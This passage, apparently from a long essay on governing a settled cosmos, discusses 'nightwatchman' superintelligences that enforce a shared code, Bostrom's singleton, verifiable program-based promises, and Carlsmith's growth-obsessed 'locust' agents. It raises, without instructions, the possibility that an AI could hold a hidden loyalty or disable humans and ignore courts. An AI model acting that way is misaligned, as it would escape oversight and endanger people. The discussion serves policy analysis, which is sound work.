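The nightwatchman would have to notice anyone building a superweapon, preparing an unauthorized launch or trying to block its surveillance. Forethought thinks it might need to monitor every large industrial site in a system. Forethought compares this with the "freedom tags" Bostrom imagined in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), devices that everyone would wear so that the authorities could catch anyone making a weapon of mass destruction. Forethought hopes that monitoring industry would be enough and that individuals could keep their privacy. Whether that is enough depends on how much equipment it takes to cause a catastrophe, which nobody knows.

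Surveillance could vary with the danger. Forethought would accept loose monitoring for evasion of galactic taxes, since a few evaders would do little harm, and keep the strictest monitoring for experiments that could destroy everything. The inhabitants would govern themselves in all other matters.

Forethought says that no present government should have this power, because tools that find terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably do only one narrow job. Without strong guarantees of this, Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal. That condition is right but hard to meet, because the guarantee would have to hold for an AI far more capable than the people who checked it, across an enormous number of copies and for billions of years.

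### A single highest authority

Bostrom calls a world with one decision-making body at the top a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he wrote that this body can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton makes private arsenals unnecessary because nobody inside its territory can hope to win a war. This requires that one body has gained supremacy, by agreement or by force, and that its parts keep acting together.

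A network of nightwatchmen comes close to meeting Bostrom's definition of a singleton. No single ruler would give daily orders, but every system would be under the same code and an enforcer that nobody could defeat. The network would differ from a more ambitious singleton mainly by leaving more decisions to other people. Forethought contrasts its plan with a wise AI that makes all the important decisions in each system, and argues that its plan may involve close to the least lock-in that can still prevent a catastrophe.

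*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes how rivals on Earth might create such an authority by agreement. The United States and China, racing toward superintelligence and afraid of war, would jointly build an AI whose main task was to keep the peace. It would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of any superintelligence that could overpower it. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, for example, it would warn Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. It would also keep improving itself so that other AI systems could safely become more capable too.

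Each government would need a way to check that the AI followed the agreed rules and had no hidden loyalty. If they couldn't trust a single system, each might build its own, with the Chinese one overseeing the United States and its allies and the American one overseeing everyone else. This would restore some balance, but it is unclear what would happen if the two systems disagreed about Taiwan.

A commenter on the proposal doubted that the main obstacle is a lack of ways to make binding promises. Governments could already agree to launch a nuclear attack on anyone who broke a treaty, and could find fairly impartial human judges, but they have seldom wanted to do either. The commenter thought that an AI enforcer that could not abuse its power might be a bigger improvement. Unlike the League of Nations and the UN, a nightwatchman with its own forces would not depend on members that could refuse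 to act.

### Binding promises between AI systems

AI systems might not need a ruler if each could prove that it would not attack. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's contest, two parties with 100 units each spend 50 on arms because neither can rely on the other's promise to spend only 10. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how parties could solve this kind of problem if each acted through a computer program that the other could read. Both could adopt this rule:

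- If the other side's program is identical to this one, spend 10 on arms.
- Otherwise, spend 50.

When both parties use the rule, each receives 90. If one used any other program, its rival would spend 50, and the party that switched could expect at most 50. So neither has a reason to cheat, and both stay independent.

The solution works only if the program controls all of a party's weapons. A rival with a hidden factory could display the peaceful program and build a fleet anyway. Each party must also see what the other is running now, but between stars it can see only what the other was running years ago. In an example from Forethought, Earl, on Earth, runs computers that produce pleasure for the sake of Andy, in Andromeda, and Andy promises to run copies of Earl in return. From a distance, the two kinds of computing might look the same. Even if Earl could tell them apart, 2 million years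 might pass before he learned that Andy had cheated, and Andy would have had all the benefit in the meantime.

To make such promises reliable, each party would need a trusted observer beside the other's computers, with the power to act on what it saw. The two parties could design the observer together, inspect it as they built it and send a copy to each system. This observer would be very much like a nightwatchman. Within one solar system, where inspections are quick, binding promises might replace a central authority, but between distant stars the promises would probably depend on local enforcement.

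Legal scholars have argued that humans and AI systems face a similar problem under today's law. Neither side can hold the other to a bargain, so each may do best by destroying or disabling the other, even with great losses. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. This might give both sides a reason to keep trading as long as courts were stronger than either. It would offer much less protection against an AI system that could ignore a court's judgment.

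### Rivals that want the arms race

Treaties, binding promises and jointly built enforcers all depend on the parties preferring to have fewer weapons. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on other things, so in principle they can agree to end it. The harder problem is a rival that values growth, consumption or weapons for their own sake. Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts", a label he regretted later in the talk. Because they want the weapons themselves, they can't agree to give them up for something better.

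The distinction depends on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategy works for anyone else. Someone who wants happy lives and someone who wants paperclips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they use them at the end. Both want resources left to use, so neither would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, though a locust might.

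A small extension of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's contest shows how much harm such a neighbor could do. Two parties have 100 units each, and decisiveness is 1. The locust spends everything on arms, and the other party chooses its best response:

| | Ordinary rival | Locust |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arming share when k is 1 | 50% | 41% |
| What the party can expect to have left | 50 | 17 |
| Arming share when k is 0.01 | 2% | 9% |
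| What the party can expect to have left | 98 | 82 |

If defenders have no advantage, a peaceful party loses most of what it has, even though it spends slightly less on arms than it would against an ordinary rival. If defenders have a hundredfold advantage, it keeps most of its wealth but has to spend over four times as much on arms. Greenblatt, who thinks defense will probably dominate, estimated in a comment on the talk that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation.

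Carlsmith is right that a locust would reject disarmament, but it might still agree to stay behind a border. An agent that wants as many weapons as possible has a reason to avoid a war that would destroy more of them than it could gain. Deterrence could therefore work where arms control fails, although the peaceful side would have to maintain its defenses forever. A locust that valued fighting for its own sake would reject both disarmament and a border.

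Such agents may also be rare. Carlsmith concedes that locusts are an edge case he picked from all possible value systems, and that they may never arise. But he thinks competition could push ordinary agents in this direction, because those that come to value growth for its own sake may outgrow the rest. If a locust and its neighbor started equally rich and had room to expand, and the locust's economy grew by 2 percent a year while its neighbor's grew by 1.9 percent, the locust would be about 18,000 times as rich after 10,000 years. Agents could also gain an advantage by lying freely, reflecting less before they act or having no frail humans to protect.

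### Early restraint and top-down control

A locust is easiest to restrain before it has grown. Carlsmith lists possible measures, including banning the creation of such agents and limiting space settlement, reproduction, technological progress or military power. A nightwatchman could enforce several of these. By controlling departing probes, it would also stop a locust that had taken over one system from spreading to others.

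Carlsmith calls these measures scary. He compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy warned that one of them would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to keep any group from becoming dangerous can also deny groups their independence. It might become totalitarian, or merely incompetent, protecting old ways of living from better ones as guilds and monopolies have done. It would also have to predict which values will become dangerous, long before they hurt anyone.

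Even so, Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of restraint on competition. The case is strongest for narrow limits on actions. A rule against launching probes without a nightwatchman applies to everyone, locusts included, and an enforcer can check whether someone has broken it. A rule against having locust-like values would require the enforcer to inspect minds, and people who merely admired strength or wanted large families might fail the test. The rule on probes would leave some locusts free to arm within their own systems, but they would have to defeat the local nightwatchman before they could threaten anyone elsewhere.

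If k is very low between stars, owners could defend themselves against locusts with modest resources, and the threat of conquest alone would not justify so much control. Forethought assumes that defense has the advantage but still favors nightwatchmen, mainly because of the harm that defense can't prevent.

### Who would guard the weak

A nightwatchman protects whatever the code treats as someone's property. This could be worth more than any arsenal to the owner of a single star, but only if the code recognizes their claim. *On owning galaxies* doubts that human property will mean anything to a superintelligence, and a nightwatchman could resolve that concern only if its builders had made it respect human property claims. Weak owners would need this protection in place before the strong no longer needed their consent.

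*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that China might join only if the rules made an exception for Taiwan, an exception it calls sad but perhaps necessary. It also suggests that the AI could settle unclear cases by working out a fair bargain among the world powers in proportion to their strength. Both compromises might help prevent a war between the largest states, but partly by giving up the claims of smaller ones.

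The same proposal is more protective of people who have no part in the negotiations. It compares an early division of space to an imagined treaty in 1700 that gave England the whole Milky Way outside Earth in exchange for Canada. The powers of 1700 did not represent later generations and did not know what they would be giving up. The nightwatchman would therefore block early claims to other stars. A commenter replied that it may be impossible to postpone the division of space, because once war is ruled out, each party's bargaining power depends on what it gets if no deal is reached, and that is hard to specify for unclaimed space. Major powers might reject any nightwatchman whose rules for that case seemed to leave them worse off, so they might have to agree on how to divide space before building one.

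Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even a democracy could become autocratic once its economy and army no longer needed human labor. To keep any one country from dominating, it suggests building advanced AI through a multilateral project or giving other democracies a larger role in making computer chips. Either would give weaker parties something to withhold while the code was still being negotiated.

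Strict enforcement could also make an unfair division permanent. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that *AI 2040* would let pre-AI wealth shape who ends up owning the cosmos, and predicts that people will become much more open to redistribution once they can no longer improve their position by working. A nightwatchman that protected small owners from large ones would also protect the owner of a galaxy from people who had sold their share or never received one. Those people could change the division only through the authority that updates the nightwatchman's code, so it would matter greatly whether influence over that authority was allocated per person or by the number of stars owned.

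People living in a star system that someone else controls could be the least protected. Forethought's code would let each system govern itself unless it created astronomical suffering, so a ruler could treat a few million subjects badly without breaking any rule. The nightwatchman would stop an outside rescue fleet as an invasion, and if it treated the star as the ruler's property, it would also stop the subjects from overthrowing the ruler. A right to leave would help them only if the code also required someone to provide a ship and a destination.
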